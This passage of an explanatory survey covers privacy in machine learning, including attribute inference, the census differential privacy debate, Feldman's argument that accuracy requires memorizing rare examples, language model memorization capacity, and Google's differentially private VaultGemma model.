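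*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks that infer a missing characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, with guesses that don't use the model. Imputation means filling in a missing value from the known ones, and survey researchers have studied it since the 1970s without regarding it as a privacy problem. The paper used one dataset based on census records and another of Texas hospital patients. In three of the four tests, always guessing the most common value beat three of the published or adapted attacks. The attack that consistently beat this baseline already included imputation, and it was about as accurate as imputation alone.

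The researchers then gave attackers different amounts of outside data. Each attacker ranked a set of patients by how likely they were to be Hispanic, and the researchers counted how many of the top 100 were Hispanic. A black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker can also look inside it and find the units whose activity best tracks the characteristic.

| Records the attacker has from the same population | Imputation, no model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
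|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

Attackers with 5,000 records of their own hardly needed the model, but for those with only 50, access to its inner workings roughly doubled the number of correct guesses. Jayaraman and Evans attribute the gain to what the model reveals about the population, since the risk was the same for people whether or not their records were in the training data. Neither differentially private training nor removing vulnerable records prevented it.

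Whether these results show a leak depends on the standard used. Differential privacy doesn't count an inference as a leak if it works equally well on people whose records aren't in the data, but Dalenius's standard does, because the attacker with 50 records has learned a lot from the model about particular people's ethnicity.

Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that such inferences are worth worrying about. His attack builds a classifier entirely from differentially private answers. The attacker asks how often a sensitive trait, such as a disease, occurs with each value of some ordinary characteristics, such as age band or occupation. These counts cover many people, so the noise added for privacy barely affects them. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the characteristics as separate pieces of evidence, then combines the counts to predict the trait for anyone whose age and occupation are known.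 Jayaraman and Evans agree with Cormode that population statistics pose a privacy risk if they allow more accurate guesses about a person, whether or not that person was in the data.

That seems to describe the risk correctly. But it doesn't mean a privacy method should try to remove the risk, because an epidemiologist would want the same counts.

### Surnames, addresses and the 2020 census

In April 2021 the Census Bureau demonstrated the differentially private system it planned to use for the 2020 census by releasing 2010 census results processed with it. One version used ε = 12.2 and a stricter one used ε = 4.5. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested how the added noise would affect electoral maps and voting rights lawsuits.

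Analysts in these lawsuits often have to estimate each voter's race or ethnicity, because most states' voter lists don't record it. They use the voter's surname and address. Suppose a country is 20 percent Hispanic, half of the people with a certain surname are Hispanic, and a voter with that surname lives on a block that is 60 percent Hispanic. The surname alone gives even odds that the voter is Hispanic. Hispanic residents are three times as common on the block as in the country, and other residents are half as common (40 percent against 80), so the odds become six to one, or 86 percent. If the voter moved to a block that was 5 percent Hispanic, the estimate would fall to about 17 percent.

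Kenny and colleagues made such predictions for about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina and found them about as accurate with the protected data as with the original 2010 figures. In the first version of their paper, they took this as a sign that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

Ten researchers, including Dwork, Naor and Smith, replied within days in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines et al., 2021). They compare the voters with a 40-year-old smoker, "Mr. S", whose raised cancer risk can be inferred from research done before he was born. Surname and address predict a voter's ethnicity in the same way that smoking predicts Mr. S's cancer risk. The prediction changes if the voter moves or takes another name, so they regard it as a fact about how names and places relate to ethnicity: "It is not a privacy compromise,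 it is science." In their view, the unchanged accuracy shows that the protected data remain useful.

The reply is convincing on this point. An accurate prediction can't show that the census leaked a voter's answers unless the prediction depends on those answers. The comparison with non-participants is hard to make because a census tries to include everybody, but we can consider the effect of changing one person's answer. On a block with 200 residents, this would change the Hispanic share by half a percentage point and have almost no effect on the prediction. On a block with two residents, it would change the share by 50 points, so the prediction would depend heavily on the voter's own form. Accuracy averaged over millions of voters doesn't distinguish these cases.

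The reply defends the principle of differential privacy better than it defends the particular budgets. At ε = 4.5 the multiplier is about 90, and at ε = 12.2 it is about 200,000, so the formula by itself guarantees very little about a complete record. The Bureau then decided to raise the budget further to make the data more accurate. Kifer and colleagues object to judging the system by one number, since the guarantee can be much stronger for particular inferences than for the whole record. Their objection is fair, but it means the case for the census system depends on more detailed analysis than the smoker analogy provides.

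In the August 2021 version of their paper, Kenny and colleagues emphasized usefulness. The predictions were equally accurate overall, but those for individual voters often changed. When they used the protected data to reanalyze a voting-rights case about a New York school district, they identified too few minority voters and found fewer districts where minorities were a majority.

### When other people's records give someone away

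The smoker example is easy to accept partly because the link between smoking and cancer holds across millions of people. Many inferences are about much smaller groups. *what can differentially privacy actually protect* (2024) gives the example of flu in a community where infections are strongly correlated. If someone samples residents and publishes a noisy count of how many are infected, an attacker can probably still guess any resident's status, including those outside the sample.

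The reason is the same as for Bob's matching patients in Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, and the effect can be large. Suppose fifty people on a ship always catch flu together or not at all. The true count is 0 or 50, and at ε = 0.1 the noise is typically about 14, so it is usually clear from the published number which count is true. An attacker who initially thinks a certain passenger is as likely to be ill as not can become more than 99 percent sure. The release still satisfies differential privacy, because removing that passenger's record changes the count by at most one.

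Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure this kind of exposure directly. Their **inferential privacy** parameter is based on the largest factor by which a release could change an attacker's belief about one person's record, given a stated set of starting beliefs. The parameter equals ε if people's records are independent, but it can be much larger if they are related. It stays fairly small when the relationships are weak or when each person's data is strongly related to only a few others'.

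Heredity and contagion create positive correlations: if one person has a gene or an infection, others are more likely to have it too. For such yes-or-no data, Ghosh and Kleinberg derive an exact formula for the worst case from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors. The worst case occurs with an ordinary procedure, adding noise to a total. As ε increases, an attacker's possible gain grows gradually at first, but past a critical value it can jump, much as a material can suddenly become magnetic. An agency that raised ε slightly could therefore expose people far more than it expected.

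They also question how far the smoking example generalizes. That smoking causes cancer is a simple fact about a population, but a study might also publish a model of over a thousand decision trees that predicts cancer from age, diet and family history, and whose contents could reflect private details of the participants. Differential privacy would limit what the model reveals through any one participant's record, but what it reveals through related records depends on how the participants' data are correlated.

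Genomes are the clearest practical case. *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* notes that a genome identifies its owner even without a name, and that many people want to keep their relatives' genomes private as well as their own. Under the group bound, the records of a family of five could change the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of exp(5ε). This factor is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1, which is still meaningful protection, but about 148 at ε = 1.

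Whether these examples are failures of differential privacy is disputed. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, McSherry objected to the underlying paper's statement that private methods need an assumption about the data for their guarantees to hold. The formula supports McSherry, since it covers every pair of databases that differ by one record, however the records are related. Correlation only undermines the further conclusion that an observer will learn little about a person. But a passenger whose flu becomes public is unlikely to care whose record revealed it, and people who hear that their data is "private" may well expect observers to learn little about them.

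### Stating which secrets to protect

Protecting single records doesn't always protect the facts people care about, so Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework has the designer name those facts. As *IHP "Nexus" Workshop on Privacy and Security* (2016) explains, the designer lists the secrets to protect and a class of probability distributions that might have produced the data. The designer also pairs up secrets that an observer shouldn't be able to tell apart, such as "this passenger has flu" and "this passenger doesn't". The output must be almost equally likely under both secrets in a pair, for every distribution in the class. If one distribution has the whole ship falling ill together, the noise must be large enough to hide a difference of fifty people.

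This can also allow less noise than protecting everything a person contributes. Suppose a fitness tracker records someone's activity every minute, and an app publishes how much of the day went to each activity. Hiding the whole day takes noise on the order of 1,440 minutes, which makes the totals useless. Hiding a single minute takes very little noise, but the person was probably doing the same thing a minute earlier, so the totals would still reveal the activity. With Pufferfish, the designer can declare the activity at any one moment to be the secret and describe how quickly activities usually change. If they change about every half hour, noise somewhere between one minute and a whole day may be enough.

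The guarantee then depends on the designer's assumptions. It doesn't apply if the true relationships among the records are stronger than any distribution in the class allows. If the class is too broad, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own no-free-lunch theorem applies.

In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013) raise a different objection to Pufferfish. They see it as an attempt to formalize Dalenius's goal, because it keeps an attacker's beliefs after a release close to their beliefs before it. Pufferfish can therefore forbid publishing the link between smoking and cancer. This seems to depend on the chosen distributions. If they all include the link already, publishing it doesn't change the attacker's beliefs, but if some leave the link uncertain, the study's result changes what the attacker believes about every smoker.

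Their alternative keeps the comparison that differential privacy makes, but lets the designer choose what to compare. The designer specifies two functions of the dataset X, where priv(X) is the information to protect and alt(X) is a "scrubbed" version of the data. The real release must reveal almost nothing about priv(X) beyond what a release based only on alt(X) could have revealed. Setting priv(X) to one person's record and alt(X) to everyone else's data gives differential privacy, if the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data.

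One can choose priv(X) and alt(X) differently to protect other secrets. Bassily and colleagues give the example of schools that pool their students' data. Each school may want assurance that people will learn no more about a student than if the whole school had stayed out, so priv(X) is one student's record and alt(X) is the data without anyone from that school. One could treat genomes similarly, with priv(X) as one person's genome and alt(X) as the data without that person's whole family. The link between smoking and cancer could still be published, because removing any one school or family would not erase it.

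Bassily and colleagues also let the designer account for what an attacker doesn't know. If Facebook published the exact average income of its users, it would violate differential privacy, which must protect each user even from an attacker who knows every other user's income. No real attacker knows that much, so uncertainty about millions of other incomes protects each user without added noise, and the statistics are more accurate. But the protection fails against someone who knows more than the designer assumed. Releases that are safe individually may also be unsafe together, since the framework has no general rule for adding up budgets as differential privacy does.

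In principle, the same approach could cover Alice's divorce, which Bob told Charlie about. The divorce would be priv(X), and alt(X) would leave out both Alice's and Bob's messages about it. But someone would first have to identify those messages, and a developer training a language model on billions of web pages has no list of which pages contain which people's secrets.

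## Rare examples: when accuracy requires remembering individuals

Without such a list, a developer could try a blunter rule and stop the model from learning anything that depends on a single record. Differential privacy with a small budget comes close to this. It would block a phone number that appears on one web page, but also a bird species that appears in one photograph. Feldman proved that when data contain many rare groups, these losses add up, and a learner can avoid them only by memorizing some useless examples too.

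### Why fitting oddities can help

Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate methods for training image classifiers fitted even mislabeled photographs. Image classifiers in 2019 typically got 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right, but often only 50 to 80 percent of new ones. The same training methods could fit more than 90 percent of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, even when all the labels were random. In textbook theory, a good method should ignore mislabeled photographs, because fitting them teaches a model nothing about other photographs.

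A label such as "bird" covers many subpopulations, such as one species in flight or another half hidden by leaves. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, a group that makes up about 1/n of all data will often appear exactly once. Memorizing the label of that single example, called a singleton, helps the model label future members of the group.

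A singleton can also come from a group so rare that no other member is likely to turn up, and memorizing its label is then pointless. But the learner can't distinguish the two cases, because a single example doesn't show how common its group is. To benefit from the useful singletons, the learner has to memorize the useless ones as well.

### An example with 1,000 photographs

Suppose a model must say whether the bird in a photograph belongs to a legally protected species. It can only guess about kinds of photograph it has never seen, and those guesses are right half the time. Half of all bird photographs belong to 500 uncommon kinds, each of which makes up one photograph in 1,000. The other half belong to 500,000 extremely rare kinds, each of which makes up one in a million. The model trains on 1,000 photographs.

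Each uncommon kind has about a 37 percent chance of appearing exactly once, which gives about 184 singletons. About 500 other photographs are freaks, and nearly all of them are also singletons.

| | Uncommon kinds | Freak kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Singletons in the training data | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of future photographs that match one of these singletons | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| Extra errors if the model guesses instead of memorizing | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

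If the learner could identify which singletons were outliers, it could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. Since it can't, it must either memorize all 684 singletons or have an error rate up to 9.2 percentage points higher.

The accuracy lost by ignoring singletons depends on how common each kind is. Suppose we replace the 500 uncommon kinds with 50 common ones, each making up one photograph in 100. Each common kind then appears about ten times and almost never just once. There are still about 500 singletons, but they are all freaks, and ignoring them lowers accuracy by only 0.025 points. Feldman proves that, in general, the loss is substantial if groups with frequencies near 1/n make up much of the data, and negligible if there are no such groups.

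### The theorem

For singletons, Feldman's theorem is:

> expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The "lowest achievable error" is the best that any algorithm could do with the same data and the same prior knowledge, so it is usually well above zero. The number τ₁ is the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once:

> τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

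Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group, and E is the average over its possible frequencies. A group with frequency α appears exactly once in n examples with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula therefore averages the possible frequencies, weighting each by how likely it is to produce a singleton.

In the bird example, 184 singletons come from groups with frequency 0.001 and 500 from groups with frequency 0.000001, so τ₁ is about 0.00027. A model that guesses on all 684 gets about 342 wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 is 9.2 percent, as before. The full theorem adds similar terms for groups that appear twice, three times and so on.

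Feldman also calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting singletons when the data follow a Zipf distribution. In this standard model of long-tailed data, the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. In a task with ten labels, the best possible error is about 15 percent, and the error of a learner that doesn't fit the singletons is about 7 percentage points higher.

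Strictly, the theorem is about fitting examples, which requires memorization only when the model can't predict the label from the other examples. The memorization score is then high. A model may need to memorize even a wrong label. If a photograph is the only one of its kind, its given label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. But if a photograph of a cat is labeled "chair", hundreds of other cat photographs show that the label is wrong, so memorizing it is unnecessary and can do harm.

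Differential privacy prevents this kind of fitting. Feldman shows that even a weak version, which hides only the labels, caps the chance of fitting an unpredictable label at about exp(ε) times the chance of guessing it. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 0.1, the chance is at most about 11 percent.

The accuracy loss also differs between groups of people. Feldman considers a ten-label task in which no example's memorization score can exceed 0.5, a limit with about the same effect as ε = 1.8. The limit adds about 1.5 points of error for a population with 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and about 3.5 points for one with the same makeup but only 10,000 examples. If a developer trains one model on both populations, the minority has more than twice as much added error for the same protection.

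### What happened when researchers removed memorized pictures

Feldman's populations are mathematical inventions, so the theorem can't show that real data have enough groups with frequencies near 1/n for the loss in accuracy to matter. Feldman and Zhang tested this in 2020 on ImageNet and two smaller collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small pictures with 100 different labels). To estimate memorization scores, they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the others, giving each model a random 70 percent of the examples.

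About 32 percent of the ImageNet training photographs had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Training without them reduced accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by about 2.6 points. The memorized photographs therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabeled or hard to make out.

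This supports the theory, but a loss of 3.4 points seems small for discarding nearly a third of the data. Even that figure may overstate how much accuracy drops when models forget individual details, because the models also lost any general patterns they could have learned from those photographs.

Cross-influence gives more direct evidence. The theory predicts that many memorized examples each help with a few similar new ones. Feldman and Zhang looked for training pictures with a memorization score of at least 0.25 that also raised the chance of a correct answer on some test picture by at least 0.15.

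| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures that depend on a memorized training picture | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Number that depend on only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

MNIST has few such pairs, as the theory predicts, because handwritten digits vary little and each has thousands of examples. For CIFAR-100, the researchers also retrained the model without the training pictures in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent overall and from 72.1 to 45.4 percent on the 888 test pictures that depended on them. Those test pictures accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

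Some of this is an artifact of how people assembled the collections. When a training picture had an influence above 0.4 on another picture, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were unrelated photographs of similar-looking things.

If a network stored memorized labels mainly in its last layer, a developer could perhaps replace that layer and keep the rest. To test this, Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 pictures then had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization therefore seems to happen in the earlier layers, which also turn pictures into general-purpose features.

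### When a model must keep the whole example

A label such as "protected" reveals little about a photograph. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) asked when an accurate model must also retain the rest of the example. They constructed tasks with n training examples of d bits each, so the dataset contains at most nd bits. They proved that every near-optimal learner for these tasks must produce a model that contains at least a fixed fraction of nd bits of information about its training examples, however large n and d become.

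To separate general regularities from individual secrets, they imagine an observer who knows everything about the population but hasn't seen the dataset, and they measure how much the model reduces this observer's uncertainty about the dataset. Because the observer already knows the general patterns, the measure counts only information specific to the sample.

One of their tasks is to recognize which group a new example belongs to. Suppose each example is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no features. Members of a group all have the same values for about 170 of them, and the rest are random. Two members of the same group agree on about 585 features (the 170 shared ones and half of the other 830), while two unrelated examples agree on about 500. A learner with a full copy of one member can therefore recognize another quite reliably.

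But a learner that has seen only one member can't tell which 170 features matter. If it kept a random 100 of the 1,000, a true match would agree on about 58 of them, and around 20 of the 500 groups would be wrong but match at least as well by luck. For the proof, Brown and colleagues make the fixed features so few that even a full copy is only just enough, so the learner can't discard much and ends up storing hundreds of coin tosses that have nothing to do with the group.

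Another task is a simplified version of what language models do. Each group has a hidden string of d bits. A training example consists of the group's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, possibly with errors, and the learner must predict the next bit. Because a future question could be about any position, the learner must keep everything it has seen. Brown and colleagues prove that on this task, as a learner approaches the best possible accuracy, its model must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples.

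More data can remove the need to remember individuals. If the learner in the first task has ten members of a group, all ten agree on the 170 fixed features and on only about two others by chance, so it can discard the remaining 828 or so. Comparing members lets the learner separate the group's general pattern from individual peculiarities, which is impossible with only one member. Brown and colleagues show that for some of their tasks, a learner with enough data needs only a far smaller model.

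With 500 equally common groups, a sample of a few thousand examples would contain few or no singletons. In long-tailed data, a larger sample also brings in rarer groups, so new singletons may keep appearing.

### Recovering the examples

A proof that a model contains information doesn't show that anyone can extract it. Brown and colleagues tested whether an attacker could, using artificial data from the first task, with n = 500 examples, d = 1,000 features and 500 groups. They trained both a logistic regression classifier, which is a simple linear model, and a small neural network with one hidden layer. The attacker could submit any list of features and see the probability the classifier gave to each group. The attacker also knew the names of some groups that had appeared only once in training.

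One attack starts from a random list and sets each feature in turn to whichever value makes the classifier more confident that the list belongs to the target group. The other tests each feature on many random lists and takes a majority vote. Random guessing would get about half the features wrong.

| | Features wrong, one list adjusted step by step | Features wrong, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0% | 33.1% |
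| Neural network | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Using the better attack for each classifier, the attacker recovered more than 97 percent of the features, most of which were irrelevant to the task. The network also stored the examples before they helped it classify new ones. In one run, after about 750 training steps, it still misclassified almost every new member of the singleton groups, but an attacker could already recover almost 90 percent of the original examples' features.

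These results show that ordinary training methods can lead models to store whole examples, even when no one intends it. They don't show how often this happens outside artificial data. Real attackers may not know which label to target, and real examples seldom consist mostly of independent random bits.

### How much a language model can hold

If accuracy can require a model to store nd bits, the model's size matters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a language model can hold. They first had to separate what they call unintended memorization (information about a particular dataset) from generalization (information about the process that produced the data).

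Their definition uses compression. If a model gives a text probability p, one can encode the text with that model's help in about log₂(1/p) bits, so predictable texts take few bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

> unintended memorization = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts the text better)

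Suppose the reference model has learned how phone numbers look but assigns equal probability to all ten million possible endings of one number. It needs about 23 bits to encode those seven digits. If the trained model gives the right ending a 50 percent chance, it needs 1 bit, so it has memorized about 22 bits. Both models need almost no bits to encode "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so the measured memorization is close to zero.

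The new definition seems to improve on the memorization score in one respect, because it counts the company credit card number in hundreds of staff emails as memorized, provided the reference model never saw those emails. But if the reference model has memorized the number too, it counts as general knowledge. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on larger collections that included the trained model's own data, so they may have undercounted secrets of this kind.

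To measure capacity, they removed generalization. They trained small GPT-style language models on strings of 64 tokens (the units of text a model processes). They picked each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 704 bits and nothing in it helped to predict any other string. Anything a model learned about the strings was therefore memorization.

The total number of memorized bits rose with dataset size, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorized bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go toward memorization.

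The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels on a different family of small models. Both numbers are lower bounds, because training may not produce the most efficient way to store the data.

### When there is more data than room

When a model is trained on more random strings than it can hold, the total amount it stores stays flat and the average per string falls. Real text differs because it contains patterns the model can reuse. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory is that a model with no room left to store texts separately has to rely on what they have in common.

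The researchers also tried to extract training texts by giving a model the first 32 tokens and checking whether it continued correctly. This always worked with very small datasets. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell until it almost matched the rate for texts the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predictable text rather than memorization.

These results need not conflict with Feldman's argument, even though a model with too much data seems to stop memorizing just when it is learning general patterns best. The results describe averages, and a model that memorizes little on average can still memorize individual secrets. The researchers mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token, which is too little to have memorized a typical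 passage. But if it stored nothing else, the same capacity would be enough for more than a billion seven-digit phone numbers at 23 bits each.

Duplicates make the averages even less reassuring. Morris and colleagues found that careful deduplication is extremely important for measuring extraction accurately, and ordinary training data may contain many copies of the same text.

A model with room for far fewer than nd bits can't be near-optimal on Brown and colleagues' tasks, so their lower bounds don't require it to memorize any particular record. Large language models are probably in a similar position with rare facts, since they can't store them all and each missing fact slightly lowers their accuracy.

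### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The theorems assume data with many groups near the 1/n frequency, and text seems to fit this assumption. They also define accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, so memorizing a fact helps only if the fact comes up again. The zip code of a hamlet may well appear in future text, but a private phone number from one web page may never reappear, and then memorizing it wouldn't improve accuracy.

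The crucial assumption is that the learner can't tell these cases apart. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods confuse unusual but valid examples with errors and noise, so privacy methods that suppress the noise also discard unusual examples that matter for fairness. They want researchers to treat the two separately, and they describe possible tests, such as checking whether separately trained models agree about an example.

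Feldman's argument implies that one example can't settle the question by itself, but a developer often has other information. Phone numbers have a recognizable format, so a filter can remove many of them before training with little loss of accuracy. This is much harder with a sentence saying that Alice is getting divorced, because it looks just like a sentence about a celebrity's divorce, which thousands of people may ask about later. The theorem therefore matters most for secrets that look like ordinary facts.

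Brown and colleagues also assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. In real text, a model can often work out part of a rare fact from related ones, which reduces what it has to memorize. Brown and colleagues still expect weaker versions of their results to hold, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the learner can't tell apart.

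Accurate models also need not always fit their training data. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe a simple prediction problem in which they must fit it badly. Every training example contains the same signal plus a large component of its own, and the predictor is a weighted sum of the examples. Recovering the signal at full strength requires weights so large that each example's own component pushes its prediction far past the right answer. New examples lack those components, so their predictions are about right. In one case, the best such predictor needs about 15 examples to reach an accuracy for which exact fitting needs 500.

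This doesn't refute Feldman, because every example here carries the signal, whereas a singleton is the learner's only evidence about its group. But it does show that a poor fit doesn't guarantee privacy. The individual components remain in the predictor, and Ranade and Sahai point out that unusually large errors can reveal who was in the training data just as well as unusually small ones.

### Looking facts up instead

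A model could also leave rare facts out of its parameters and look them up when needed. Whether this avoids memorization depends on where the facts come from. If the system consults a stored copy of its training data, the information has moved from the parameters to a database, and the lower bounds still apply to the system as a whole. Brown and colleagues' argument covers any method of prediction, including nearest-neighbor classifiers, which use the dataset itself as the model.

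A system that searches a source outside its training data, such as the live web, has more information than the theorems assume. It may then answer questions about rare groups without having memorized anything about them. This works only if someone has published the fact and the search finds it. Searching helps less with tasks like recognizing a rare bird, where the user may not know what to search for.

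Moving the facts into a database can still be worthwhile, because an operator can then find a phone number, delete it, or restrict who may see it. All of this is much harder when the number is spread across billions of parameters. But until the operator deletes the number or restricts access to it, anyone who can use the database can look it up.

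## VaultGemma: a language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about 1 billion parameters that it trained from scratch with differential privacy. The model is a practical test of whether a model can learn general patterns while limiting how much it learns from any single passage of text. If Feldman's argument about rare examples applies to language, such a model should be noticeably worse at rare facts.

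### How DP-SGD works

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the ones before it. For each example, a computer calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that describes how to change it to make the right tokens more likely. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, changes the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch.

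DP-SGD is the standard private version (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method). At every step, the computer:

1. picks a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion
2. calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch
3. clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer
4. adds up the clipped gradients
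5. adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every number in the sum, then divides by the batch size
6. updates the parameters with the result.

If a model has two parameters and the maximum gradient length is 1, clipping shrinks the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). An unusual passage may produce a very large gradient, but after clipping it can change the sum by at most 1. This limit holds for every possible passage, so developers can work out how much noise to add without knowing which passages are sensitive.

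Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1 billion |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Noise (standard deviation, as a multiple of the clipping limit) | 0.614 |
| ε | at most 2 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

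The last part of the method is privacy accounting, which calculates the ε for the whole training run. Accounting software finds a much smaller total than simply adding up the budgets for all 100,000 steps would give, partly because each sequence is absent from most batches. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any batch and was used about four times in total. The noise also makes a sequence's presence look more likely at some steps and less likely at others, so the evidence partly cancels out. The software tracks the probabilities of all these outcomes instead of assuming the worst case at every step.

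The number δ is an allowance for failure added to the right-hand side of the differential privacy formula. VaultGemma's δ is very small, but with 12.7 billion sequences, a training method could publish one random sequence in full and still stay within it. DP-SGD does not do this, because with Gaussian noise, protection weakens gradually rather than failing all at once.

### Why shared patterns survive

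A rough calculation shows how this procedure can favor general patterns. In units of the clipping limit, a sequence used four times can move the parameters by at most 4 in any direction. Noise also accumulates in that direction, but the random pushes partly cancel, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100,000 steps it is about 194 units, which easily hides a push of 4.

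About 50 sequences pushing in the same direction would match the noise. If one sequence in a thousand pushes that way, the total push is about 50 million units and the noise hardly matters. In real training, however, gradients change as the model learns, and a single fact usually accounts for only a small part of a 1,024-token sequence's gradient, so a fact may well need many more than 50 sequences to match the noise.

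### Large batches and small models

The noise in step 5 doesn't depend on the number of examples, so a larger batch reduces the noise in the average gradient. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this noise the noise-batch ratio. To learn how it affects training, they trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and without noise. They fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, number of training steps and noise-batch ratio.

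They found that, for a given amount of computation, the best model is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. One reason is probably that DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the total noise grows with the model while the limit on each clipped gradient stays the same. They also found that extra computation sometimes barely helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. These limits are a serious obstacle to building a private model as capable as today's best ones, which owe much of their ability to size.

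Google used an improved version of these scaling laws to choose VaultGemma's settings, and the model's final error was within 1 percent of the prediction. Training ran on 2,048 specialized chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. Random selection produces batches of slightly different sizes, so the software filled the empty places with padding. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total.

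### Did facts suffer more than skills?

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so the table also gives the score from guessing. The last column shows VaultGemma's improvement over guessing as a share of Gemma 3's.

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Share of improvement |
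|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, no options) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 28% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 66% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a description) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 39% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 11% |

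A loss of facts could explain the contrast between TriviaQA and SIQA, but probably not the result on HellaSwag. A trivia answer may appear in only a few passages, while thousands of stories illustrate how people react to an insult. HellaSwag needs few specific facts, yet VaultGemma lost more than half of the improvement there too. It did worst of all on ARC-Challenge, where questions may require both knowledge and reasoning.

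A comparison with GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, shows the opposite pattern. VaultGemma scored higher on TriviaQA (11.24 to 6.00) but lower on HellaSwag (39.09 to 47.91). This pattern probably has more to do with data than privacy, since GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, an obvious source of trivia. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude more generally that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

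Differences in training data also complicate the main comparison. VaultGemma was trained on the data mixture Google assembled for Gemma 2, while Gemma 3 was trained on a different one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma has no exactly matched non-private counterpart. Gemma 2 2B shares its data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that private training caused a large loss in performance, but only weak evidence that most of that loss was in factual knowledge.

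### What counts as one record

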